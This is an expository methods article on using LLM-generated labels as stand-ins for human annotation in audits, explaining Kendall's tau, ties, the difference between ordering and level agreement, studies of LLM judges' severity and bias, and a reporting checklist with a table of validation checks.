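# LLM-Generated Labels as Stand-Ins for Human Annotation, and When Their Errors Distort Audits

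## What LLM labels stand in for, and the statistics audits compute from them

Annotation means attaching a label to each item in a collection, such as a topic to a news article, a stance to a tweet, or a quality rating to a machine-written answer. Researchers used to hire people to do this, usually research assistants, domain experts or crowdsourcing workers. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take the same written instructions and return labels in the same format at a fraction of the price. Many researchers and auditors now use those labels as if people had given them. When the items are outputs of AI systems, the practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge".

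As a running example, suppose a company scores its chatbot's answers with an automatic quality metric, a formula that gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. An auditor wants to know whether the answers people find better get higher scores. Paying people to rate 10,000 answers would cost too much, so the auditor has an LLM rate each one from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent) and computes the rank correlation between the LLM's ratings and the metric's scores.

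The LLM's ratings are *proxy labels*. The *human reference label* is the rating a person would have given the same answer, or the average of several people's ratings. The metric being audited is the *audited score*, and the rank correlation is the *audit statistic*. The auditor's conclusion will be about the metric and human judgement. The LLM only substitutes for human raters, so its mistakes matter to the extent that they change the correlation.

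In other audits, the audited score may be a model's stated confidence, and the statistic may be a gap between two groups of users or a ranking of systems. Braun and Forell (2026), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, had five LLMs compare machine-written summaries of researchers' expertise in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. Braun and Forell then turned the wins and losses into a ranking with the Elo system from chess, and checked it against experts' judgement.

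Human reference labels are not ground truth either, because careful raters disagree and some "human" data no longer comes from humans. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text responses from crowd workers, and 44 of them had seen responses written by an LLM. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill it in. Ratings and tick-boxes may be less affected than free text, but it isn't safe to assume that all reference labels came from people.

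### Counting pairs

Rank correlations ignore the size of the numbers and look only at order. Take any two answers. If the one with the higher metric also has the higher rating, the pair is *concordant*; if it has the lower rating, the pair is *discordant*. Kendall's tau (τ) is the number of concordant pairs, C, minus the number of discordant pairs, D, divided by the number of all pairs among the n items:

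τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Four answers are enough to work it by hand. The two LLM columns come into play further down.

| Answer | Metric | Human rating | First LLM | Second LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.91 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 0.74 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| R | 0.60 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| S | 0.35 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Four answers make six pairs. P comes first and S comes last on both the metric and the human rating, so the five pairs that include P or S are concordant. The sixth pair is discordant because the metric ranks Q above R and people rank R above Q. So τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. τ is 1 when the two orders match completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations* (Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler, 2018) defines τ for continuous variables as a difference between two probabilities, which is perhaps the easiest way to read it. For two answers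 drawn at random, τ is the chance that they are concordant minus the chance that they are discordant. A τ of 0.67 therefore means that the metric and the raters agree on about five pairs in six.

**Spearman's rho (ρ)** is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of values. Without ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. In the table, Q and R are each off by one rank, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. On the same data, ρ is usually further from zero than τ, so a ρ from one audit isn't comparable with a τ from another. Kitagawa and colleagues also express ρ in terms of two comparisons, one between an item's score and a second item's score, and the other between the first item's label and a third item's label. ρ is three times the difference between the probability that these comparisons agree and the probability that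 they disagree.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits labels with only two values. Suppose the auditor counts ratings of 4 and 5 as acceptable and the rest as unacceptable. AUROC is then the chance that a random acceptable answer scores higher on the metric than a random unacceptable one, counting ties as half. The human ratings make P and R acceptable, but not Q and S. The metric ranks three of the four acceptable-unacceptable pairs correctly and puts R and Q in the wrong order, so AUROC is 0.75. An uninformative metric would have an AUROC of 0.5 and a τ of 0.

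**Pair accuracy** measures how well the LLM's labels agree with the human ratings, whereas τ, ρ and AUROC evaluate the metric. Of the pairs that the human ratings don't tie, it is the share that the LLM puts in the same order, with each LLM tie counting as half. If the LLM reverses a share e of those pairs (the *misordering rate*) and ties a share t (the *tie rate*), pair accuracy is 1 − e − t/2.

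### Ties

A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and statisticians have more than one way of dealing with it. *Tau-a* is the formula above: ties add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator, so they pull the result towards zero. *Tau-b* shrinks the denominator to compensate. With T₁ for pairs that tie only on the metric and T₂ for pairs that tie only on the label,

τ-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

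The two versions agree when there are no ties. The `kendalltau` function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns tau-b by default, so an auditor who reports "Kendall's tau" from Python has probably reported tau-b.

The LLM columns of the table show that a single tie can raise or lower the metric's tau, even when the two LLMs are equally accurate. Each LLM orders five of the six pairs as the human raters did and ties the sixth, so both have a pair accuracy of 0.92. The first LLM ties Q and R, the only pair the metric got wrong. That mistake no longer counts against the metric, so tau-a rises from 0.67 to 0.83 (tau-b to 0.91). The second LLM ties P and R, which the metric had right, so tau-a falls to 0.50 (tau-b to 0.55).

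Ties are common on a five-point scale. If the LLM spread its ratings of 10,000 answers evenly over the five levels, a fifth of the roughly 50 million pairs of answers would tie, and an uneven spread would produce more ties. With the even spread, a metric that never ties and never contradicts the order of the ratings could reach a tau-a of only 0.80 and a tau-b of only 0.89.

Machine translation researchers ran into this early because they routinely correlate automatic metrics with expert scores. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) looked at pairs of translations of the same source sentence. Metrics that prompt GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for a quality score tied between 47% and 70% of the pairs, depending on the model and language pair, while two metrics that output a continuous number tied at most 1.3%. The experts' own scores tied on 42% to 53% of pairs, often because both translations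 were free of errors, so many of the LLM ties may well have been correct. The usual versions of τ give no direct credit for a correct tie, so Deutsch and colleagues proposed an accuracy that counts a pair as right if the metric orders it correctly or correctly ties it. Pair accuracy as defined above instead skips the pairs that people leave tied.

Deutsch and colleagues also found a problem with computing τ separately for each question and averaging the results. If all the answers to one question get a 4, tau-b is undefined for that question, and in practice the question drops out of the average. When they rounded one metric's scores into a few coarse buckets, its average correlation rose by a large margin because close calls became ties and the hardest groups of answers dropped out.

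### How LLM labelling spread

The case for using LLM labels in place of human annotation dates from the spring of 2023. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had GPT-3.5 and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers label 6,183 tweets and news articles, on tasks that included relevance, topic, stance and framing. Both were given the codebooks written for the study's research assistants. Judged against the assistants' labels, the model was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers. Its labels cost less than a third of a cent each, about a thirtieth of the crowd price.

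Accuracy varied widely around the average. On the simplest task, deciding whether a text was relevant, it ranged from 59% in one dataset to 83% in another. Gilardi and colleagues also computed accuracy only on texts where both assistants had agreed, which excluded many of the hard ones. Two runs of the model agreed with each other 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 79% for the trained assistants, but these figures measure consistency, which can be high even when the labels are wrong.

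*ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023) tested GPT-4 on a task with known answers, guessing the party of the US senator who wrote each of 500 tweets. GPT-4 outperformed both of the political scientists who tried the task and the pooled vote of ten crowd workers per tweet. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) reports that He et al. found GPT-3.5 outperformed crowd workers on one of three yes-or-no classification tasks and matched them on the other two.

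*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study for chatbot answers, our running example. It collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better, and asked GPT-4 the same questions. GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. These are the figures people quote, and they exclude ties. When ties were included, and GPT-4's verdict was counted as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people. GPT-4 agreed with people at least as often as they agreed with each other on both measures, but 66% agreement should reassure an auditor much less than 85%.

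Today's models are far stronger than those, and the practice has become common. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% used an LLM as a judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reports a manual check of a set of papers on long-form generation, half of which used LLM judges. In software engineering, *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) counts 15 publications on such judges in 2024 and 26 in the first eight months of 2025.

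LLM labels have been slower to appear in the leading social science journals. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 2,143 papers published in eight of these journals between 2022 and late 2025, and found 27 that used an LLM to measure a social concept. Nearly all of the 27 used it to label or code data, most often for the paper's main analysis. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) covers 93 papers on LLM annotation in computational social science, of which only 8 argue against the practice.

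### Random and systematic error

Labels go wrong in two broad ways. *Random error* has no pattern, as when an LLM rates a borderline answer 3 on one run and 4 on the next. With *systematic error*, the mistakes have a direction, as when the LLM rates more harshly than people throughout or misreads one dialect. In Törnberg's test, every kind of labeller, human or machine, guessed "Democrat" too often, so an estimate of the Democrats' share of the tweets based on those labels would have been too high.

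The 46% from Yang and colleagues is itself computed from LLM labels, since they had LLMs read the papers. In a hand check of 110 papers, the LLMs missed no paper that used an LLM judge, but about one in six of the papers they flagged were false positives. Later filtering removed some of the false positives, but the true share is, if anything, still a little lower than 46%.

The effect of each kind of label error depends on the statistic. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) simulated a regression of students' performance on a label for how specific their goals were, with a true slope of 0.50. Clean labels gave an estimate of 0.49. Labels that were all one point too high also gave 0.49, because the shift didn't change the differences between students. Random noise in the labels shrank the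 estimate towards zero, to 0.29, an effect called *attenuation*.

Similarly, if an LLM rates each of the auditor's 10,000 answers one point too low, the average quality rating will be off by one point, but τ won't change unless the bottom of the scale creates ties. On a scale that stops at 1, for example, answers that deserved a 1 and a 2 would both get a 1. A labeller's overall harshness or leniency is called its *severity*. Random errors roughly cancel out in the average but weaken τ.

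A constant shift in the ratings leaves a correlation unchanged, but other systematic errors can distort it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes a related distinction for regression: small errors that behave like random noise mainly attenuate the coefficients, while large, systematically correlated errors make the estimates inconsistent, meaning that they settle on a wrong value however much data the researcher adds. If the LLM overrates long answers and the company's metric also rises with length, the ratings and the metric will agree on many pairs for a reason unrelated to quality, and τ will be too high. With the same ratings and a metric that falls with length, τ will be too low, perhaps below zero.

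## Stating which property of the labels the audit depends on

Before choosing an LLM or writing a prompt, the auditor has to decide what the labels must get right. The rank correlation in the running example only requires labels that put the answers in the right order. Suppose the company also wants to know what share of the answers is acceptable, meaning rated 4 or 5. If the LLM rates everything a point too low, every answer that deserved a 4 will be counted as unacceptable. If the company asks whether the chatbot does worse on medical questions than on travel questions, the auditor needs average ratings that are right for each topic.

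*Order agreement* means the LLM and people rank items in the same order. *Level agreement* means the LLM's ratings are as high and as spread out as people's, so the same share of items passes a cutoff. *Aggregate agreement* means the averages for groups of items match. An LLM can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

### Why order does not fix level

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives an example with five case summaries drafted by AI. A worker with paralegal experience rates them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means usable without edits. An LLM rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both put the summaries in the same order, so pair accuracy is 1, but the worker accepts three of the five and the LLM accepts none.

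Multiplying all of an LLM's scores within one task by a positive number a and then adding a constant b keeps the answers in the same order but can move their average to any value. The new average is m when b = m − a·x̄, where x̄ is the old average. Because a and b can differ from task to task, the scores can order the answers perfectly within every task and still give any set of task averages, and any occupation averages computed from them.

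A scale from 1 to 9 limits these shifts but still allows large ones. Suppose people rate three answers to task A 4, 5 and 6, and three answers to task B 7, 8 and 9, while an LLM gives 7, 8 and 9 to A and 4, 5 and 6 to B. The LLM orders every pair within a task correctly but ranks the two tasks in the wrong order. Lyu and Thompson counted more than 7,000 pairs of tasks in their data with a milder version of this problem. In these pairs, the LLM reproduced the workers' order within both tasks, but its average ratings for the two tasks shifted from the workers' averages in opposite directions by at least 0.6 points.

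In the same example, whether the LLM puts answers in "the right order" depends on which pairs the auditor compares. Pair accuracy is 1 when the auditor compares only answers to the same task, but 0.40 over all 15 pairs, because the LLM reverses all nine pairs that mix A with B. The auditor's τ pools answers to different tasks, so a validation that compares answers only within each task would miss errors that affect τ.

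### What happened with 33 LLM raters

Lyu and Thompson tested how much labels' accuracy in ranking answers differs in practice from their accuracy about the answers' level. They used ratings from a survey about automation, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), in which people with experience in an occupation rated LLM answers to realistic tasks from it. The ratings run from 1 to 9 and record how a manager would view the answer. Scores of 1 to 3 mean not useful, and 4 to 6 mean useful after edits. A 7 is minimally sufficient without edits, an 8 matches an average worker and a 9 is better than that. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as success because nobody then needs to edit the output.

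Their headline results are shares above that cutoff, so they depend directly on the level of the scores. Workers accepted 60% of answers overall, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. They gave 49.7% of answers a score of 8 or more, and 27.0% a score of 9. An LLM that rated every answer exactly one point too low would have put the overall share at 49.7% instead of 60%, and one that rated every answer two points too low would have put it at 27.0%.

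Lyu and Thompson took 45,796 ratings from this survey and set aside 4,501 as a test set, with tasks and workers that appear nowhere else in the data. They compared the workers' scores with those of 33 judge configurations, each a model together with its prompt and settings. The configurations came from six model families, and many were variants of the same model, so they aren't 33 independent experiments. Some prompts were *pointwise*, presenting one answer at a time, and others were *listwise*, presenting all the answers to a task (typically five) in one prompt. The comparison also included simple statistical predictors trained on the workers' ratings.

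All 33 configurations ordered answers better than chance. The median pair accuracy was 0.631, and 25 configurations reached at least 0.60. The acceptance shares, however, ran from 3.0% to 97.9%, while the workers accepted 61.1% of the same answers. A selection shows how little one figure reveals about the other:

| Labeller | Pair accuracy | Mean error, in points | Share scored 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
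| Workers | – | – | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, pointwise | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on worker ratings, pointwise | 0.596 | +1.21 | 89.8% |
| The same trained model, listwise with a worked example | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, pointwise | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, pointwise | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Word-count baseline | 0.643 | −0.05 | 43.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and the trained Qwen model rank answers equally well, but their average scores are 4.4 points apart on a nine-point scale. Llama gave almost every answer the same score, so it ranked only 5.1% of the pairs that workers ranked, and its pair accuracy is close to 0.5.

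Matching the average rating is not enough for an audit that reports a share. GPT-OSS has the smallest average error of any LLM in the study, but it still overstates the acceptance share by 17 points. Its scores vary less than the workers' scores and cluster near the cutoff, so a small shift moves many answers across it. The word-count baseline understates the share because its predictions average about 6.9, just under the cutoff, and too few of them rise above it.

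In the ordering results, that baseline came within 0.015 of the best LLM's pair accuracy, although it is only a regression on the words in each answer, with more weight on rarer words, and uses no language model. The comparison somewhat favors the baseline, since it was trained on 36,649 worker ratings and most of the LLMs had no such training. It may also have picked up the vocabulary of particular models, because the same models wrote answers in the training and test data. Even so, a pair accuracy of 0.65 on this task is weak evidence that an LLM is assessing the quality of the work. A simpler regression on answer length and position reached 0.592.

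The property an auditor validates also affects which LLM the auditor chooses. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly split the test tasks in half, picked a configuration on one half and measured it on the other. Picking by pair accuracy gave an average error of 10.5 percentage points in the acceptance share. Picking by the error in that share cut this to 5.8 points and lowered pair accuracy by only 0.018. Picking by the smallest average error was worst, at 17.3 points, because it selected GPT-OSS every time.

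### When better ordering made the group averages worse

A model's group averages can track the workers' averages less closely even as its ordering improves. Lyu and Thompson replaced the trained Qwen model's pointwise prompt with a listwise one that included a worked example. Pair accuracy rose from 0.596 to 0.658, but the correlation between the model's and the workers' averages fell from 0.215 to 0.096 for tasks and from 0.254 to 0.087 for occupations. They fixed the expected directions and minimum sizes of the changes in advance, repeated the comparison on separate tasks and workers, and got the same pattern.

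A plausible reason is that the listwise prompt tells the model to rate each answer relative to the others, so the best of five poor answers may get a high score. Consistent with this, differences between sets of answers accounted for 37.8% of the variation in the pointwise scores but only 18.1% in the listwise scores. The new prompt also added the worked example and dropped 34 other survey questions, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Four other models' ordering also improved after a similar change of prompt, with no clear change in their task or occupation averages. The result is therefore a reason to check averages separately, but not a general case against listwise prompts.

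Occupation-level verdicts were poor for most configurations. Workers accepted a majority of the sampled answers in 68.7% of 307 occupations, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.3%. GPT-OSS disagreed with the workers' majority in 30.9% of occupations, only slightly less than the 31.3% that would result from labeling every occupation acceptable.

### How far to trust these results

The study's main weakness is that each answer has only one worker rating. When a worker gives an 8 and an LLM gives a 5, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from that worker's quirks. This matters more for the ordering results than for the level results. Random errors in the workers' ratings largely cancel out in an average, so they can't explain why an LLM's ratings average 3.23 points lower. They could shift the share above a cutoff somewhat, though hardly from 61% to 3%.

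The occupation averages are especially noisy. When Lyu and Thompson split each occupation's raters into two halves, the halves' averages correlated at only 0.049. Under the usual assumptions, even LLM estimates that matched the true occupation averages exactly would correlate at only about 0.30 with the observed ones. The fall from 0.254 to 0.087 should be judged against that maximum. The workers also reported their own experience. Most of the results are exploratory because Lyu and Thompson had inspected the test data many times. Recalibrating against worker labels removed nearly all of the average error, but individual ratings remained hard to predict.

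*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides an independent case, in which 12 LLMs graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation would barely distinguish the models. But their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human scores but failed under one of the harsher models.

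A newer model's scores aren't necessarily closer to human scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, which put it further from the human scores, while an update to one of Amazon's Nova models brought its scores 125 points closer. An auditor who switched versions halfway through could mistake such a shift for a change in the essays.

Sunkavalli also tested whether severity changed which LLMs agreed best with the human scores, and found no reversal that chance couldn't explain. The test could only have detected large reversals, but the result fits the distinction between order and level. A harsh grader can be useless for applying a pass mark and still be adequate for some comparisons.

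### Agreement statistics that miss a level error

Auditors often validate an LLM with a single agreement statistic, but many of the usual ones can't show whether its labels are too high or too low overall. A correlation, for example, stays the same if every label shifts by the same amount. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) therefore recommends the intraclass correlation, which can measure absolute agreement as well as consistency.

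Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show that Pearson's correlation, Spearman's ρ and tau-b are equal on yes-or-no labels, so reporting all three adds no evidence. Swapping the numbers of false positives and false negatives also leaves these statistics unchanged, along with accuracy and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance.

In one example, people and an LLM both accept 40 of 100 answers and both reject 30. The LLM also accepts 20 that people reject and rejects 10 that people accept, so people accept 50 in total and the LLM accepts 60. If the 20 and the 10 are swapped, people accept 60 and the LLM accepts 50. Accuracy is 0.70 and kappa is 0.40 in both cases, though the LLM is too lenient in the first and too strict in the second.

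Rao and Callison-Burch suggest comparing kappa with the correlation, because the two are equal only when the LLM and people accept the same share. In the example, the shares differ by ten points, but kappa and the correlation differ by only 0.008 (0.400 against 0.408). Rao and Callison-Burch also recommend reporting the four counts, which is much clearer.

An LLM can get the acceptance share nearly right and still misjudge many individual answers. Suppose people would accept 6,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 answers. The LLM rejects 600 of those and accepts 800 of the other 4,000. Its acceptance share is 62% against a true 60%, close enough for many reports, but it has misjudged 1,400 answers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, measure the two kinds of error separately. *Decision consistency* is the share of items that the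 LLM and people both accept or both reject, here 86%. *Estimation bias* is the LLM's acceptance share minus the human share, here +2 points. An auditor needs high consistency to block bad answers and low bias to report the share.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines *sensitivity* as the share of human-accepted answers that the LLM also accepts, and *specificity* as the share of human-rejected answers that it also rejects. Here, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 80%.

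*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, reports several statistics for this reason. Correlations measure agreement on the ordering of systems, the mean absolute error measures distance from the human scale, and kappa measures agreement on the pass mark.

Rankings and regressions need their own checks. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, studied LLMs that compare texts two at a time. Agreement on individual pairs was only weakly related to the accuracy of the final ranking, both in a simulation and on two sets of human-rated texts, because agreement depends mostly on close calls, where mistakes are common but do little harm to the ranking. In regressions, the choice of LLM can change the conclusion. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* used three models to score the same work tasks for exposure to AI with the same rubric. Their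 average scores differed by a factor of 3.6, and a county-level estimate ranged from significantly negative to insignificantly positive depending on the model.

### A reporting standard and a table of checks

Lyu and Thompson propose that any evaluation which aggregates LLM scores should report six things:

1. **The level of the decision.** Name the target, such as a single answer, an occupation or a whole system, before choosing the LLM.
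2. **Ordering, with ties and coverage.** Give pair accuracy with ties counted, accuracy on the pairs that the LLM did order, and the share of pairs it ordered. If a prompt contains several answers, randomise or balance their positions and report how much position matters.
3. **Score level and distribution.** Give the average error with its direction and uncertainty, the spread of the LLM's scores relative to people's, the full distribution, and the share above each of several cutoffs.
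4. **Simple controls.** Compare the LLM with word-based predictors and group averages fitted to human labels.
5. **Uncertainty at the right level, and the reliability of the human labels.** Ratings from one task are not independent, so intervals should treat the task as the unit. Group averages carry sampling error of their own.
6. **Separate data for choosing and confirming.** After trying many configurations, re-estimate the chosen comparison on untouched data, with the expected direction or threshold fixed beforehand.

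An auditor who uses yes-or-no labels should also report two things from Rao and Callison-Burch's eleven-point checklist: the four counts of agreement and disagreement, and what happened to items the LLM declined to judge. Dropping the declined items changes the question, because the result then covers only items that both the LLM and people were willing to label.

The table lists the property of the labels that each common audit statistic depends on and a way to check for it. Every check except the one for changes over time requires human reference labels for at least a sample of the items.

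| Audit statistic | What the labels must get right | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the audited score | Order, over the same pairs that the correlation uses, with mistakes unrelated to the audited score | Pair accuracy and tie rate, separately for high and low audited scores |
| AUROC | Which items fall on each side of the cutoff, with mistakes unrelated to the audited score | Sensitivity and specificity, separately for high and low audited scores |
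| Average rating | Average level | Mean error with its direction and an interval |
| Share above a cutoff, or a win rate | Level at the cutoff | LLM share minus human share on the same items, at several cutoffs |
| Pass or fail for each item | The correct side of the cutoff, item by item | Decision consistency, with false passes and false fails counted separately |
| Ranking of systems | Order of the systems' averages | Comparison with the ranking from human labels, especially for systems far apart |
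| Gap between groups | Equal average error in every group | Mean error within each group |
| Averages for tasks or occupations | Differences between group averages | Comparison with human group averages, along with their reliability |
| Regression coefficient | Errors unrelated to the other variables | The same regression with human labels, and with a second LLM's labels |
| Change over time | The same level throughout | A fixed set of items, scored again after every model update |

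## Producing the labels, and the errors each format tends to make

To produce labels, an auditor must choose a model, write its instructions and pick a rating scale. The auditor must also decide how many answers to put in each prompt, how many times to run it, and whether to keep the model's label probabilities or only its top label. These choices affect how often the labels reverse a pair that people have ordered (the misordering rate, e) and how often they tie such a pair (the tie rate, t). Some choices lower one rate mainly by raising the other.

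### Near and far errors

On an ordered scale, a label can be wrong by one step or by several. Suppose people rated 2,000 of the 10,000 chatbot answers at each of the five levels. The LLM gives a 3 to one answer that people rated 4, and gets everything else right. That answer now ties with the 2,000 answers rated 3, but no pair of answers is reversed. If the LLM gives it a 1 instead, it ties with the 2,000 answers rated 1 and drops below the 4,000 rated 2 or 3.

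A single near error can therefore create ties but not reversals. A reversal requires either a far error or two near errors that swap adjacent ratings, as when the LLM rates a 3 as a 4 and a 4 as a 3. Near errors mostly raise t, while far errors also raise e.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, sort errors by distance and also by source. They call a one-step error *boundary ambiguity* and an error of two or more steps *conceptual misidentification*. Either kind can come from the task, because the text or the instructions allow more than one reading, or from the model. To separate the two sources, people who had no part in setting the reference labels work through a small sample with the same instructions as the LLM. If m is the share of items on which the model is off by one step, and h is the share on which these people are, then

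task-driven part = m × h/(h + m)

model-specific part = m − task-driven part

If the model makes near errors on 30% of items and people make them on 20%, the formula attributes 12 of those 30 percentage points to the task and 18 to the model. The same formula applies to far errors, with their own m and h.

Xu and colleagues applied this to four educational tasks, with 150 items each: sorting learning objectives into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, classifying tutors' teaching moves (four levels), rating how far a teacher's reply builds on a student's remark (three levels), and rating the grammar of language learners' sentences (four levels). GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four, mainly because it made fewer model-specific errors. The task-driven error differed by less than 1% between the two models. It also changed little across five prompting strategies, or when software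 optimized the prompts with up to 300 labelled examples. Xu and colleagues conclude that the task-driven error in a first, simple run predicts how much better prompting can improve accuracy.

Some of that stability comes from the formula itself. If h stays at 20% and a model's rate of near errors falls from 40% to 30%, the task-driven part falls only from 13.3 to 12 points, while the model-specific part falls from 26.7 to 18, whatever the reason for the improvement. The formula also uses only error rates, so it doesn't account for whether people and the model make errors on the same items.

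The method assumes that human error measures the ambiguity of the task. Xu and colleagues tried to limit careless mistakes by recruiting two graduate students in education, setting no time limit and splitting the work into rounds of 20 items. But their main results use 20 items per task, so one mistake changes an annotator's error rate by five percentage points. Any mistakes in the reference labels also count as ambiguity. Auditors will probably find the counts of near and far errors more useful than the split between task and model, and they can get these counts from any validation sample with an ordered scale.

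### Model and version

A stronger model usually makes fewer errors, but models also differ in the direction of their errors. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label tweets as hateful or not, and as offensive or not. Zephyr missed most of the offensive tweets, while Mistral and Qwen flagged more than half of the non-hateful tweets as hateful.

With yes-or-no labels, these two error rates determine e and t. Every pair that people order contains one harmful and one harmless tweet. The model reverses the pair if it misses the harmful tweet and flags the harmless one, so e is the product of the two rates. It ties the pair if it makes exactly one of those mistakes.

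| Task | Model | Harmful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged | e | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 7.6% | 40.4% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Hate speech | Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | 3.5% | 52.9% |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | 2.3% | 71.5% |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | 5.1% | 37.4% |
| Offensive language | Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% | 4.8% | 34.9% |

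A model that leans strongly in one direction produces many ties and few reversals. Zephyr's hate-speech labels err in both directions, and the errors cancel out, so its estimate of the share of hateful tweets matches the true figure of 43.0%. Mistral's estimate is 75.2%. But Zephyr also reverses more than twice as many pairs as either of the other two models. Its lower tie rate still gives it the best pair accuracy of the three on this task.

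All three models also labelled tweets about abortion as neutral more often than people did. People marked 67.5% of the tweets as opposed to abortion, while Zephyr marked 27.9% and Mistral and Qwen each marked 43.9%. Changing the prompt didn't reliably help. Asking for reasoning before the label raised Mistral's figure to 53.9% but lowered Qwen's to 40.7%, and adding language about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's to 37.1%.

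These are old models with 7 billion parameters, and they differ in too many ways for Kotte to identify the cause of their opposite leanings. The exact rates won't apply to current models. But larger models can also differ enormously in severity, as Lyu and Thompson found.

Combining several models can cancel out errors that they don't share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures how strongly the errors of LLM judges correlate. In its main set of ten judges, the average correlation was 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges. Among the most accurate frontier models, the correlation was 0.56, even though they came from different companies. Of the combinations tested, mixing frontier models with open ones gave the most accurate majority vote.

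Whichever model the auditor picks, it should stay on one fixed version throughout, because an update can change its severity.

### Written guidelines

Detailed instructions give the LLM and the human raters the same definition to work from. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that clear classification rules generally improve agreement between LLM and human raters, and that much apparent error is ambiguity in the codebook, the document that defines the labels. It recommends that researchers first hand-code a small random sample to see how often the rules give a clear answer.

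*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that if the guidelines lack concrete examples for each point on the scale, a model may score surface features such as fluency or promotional language. For chatbot answers, the guidelines could define a 3 as "answers the question but leaves out a step the user needs" and include an example. Such examples should mainly reduce near errors, and therefore ties. For far errors, Xu and colleagues suggest rewriting the definition of the concept. If the model scores fluency and the company's metric also favors it, the model's errors will be related to the audited score.

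Good agreement with human annotators doesn't prove that an LLM is following the codebook. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) tests this by putting label names, definitions and worked examples in conflict. An auditor can run a similar test by swapping the definitions of two labels. If the output stays the same, the LLM is relying on the usual meanings of the label names. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. According to *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), the LLM may have misapplied a clear rule, the codebook may not cover the case, or the reference label may be doubtful.

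Rewriting the prompt until the labels look right is a poor substitute for checking them. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 people revised their prompts without reference labels to check against. After four or more rounds, only 9 had improved their labels' accuracy.

### Scale length

A short rating scale is easy to define but forces ties. A longer one allows finer distinctions, which the LLM may not be able to make.

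Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six LLMs rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the two groups' average scores, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The 0–5 scale therefore looks like a sensible default, but the best scale varied by task. For chatbot answers, agreement was highest on 0–10 (0.570, against 0.517 on 0–5), though each task had only 25 items. Raters could use fractions, so we can't tell from this study how scale length affects ties.

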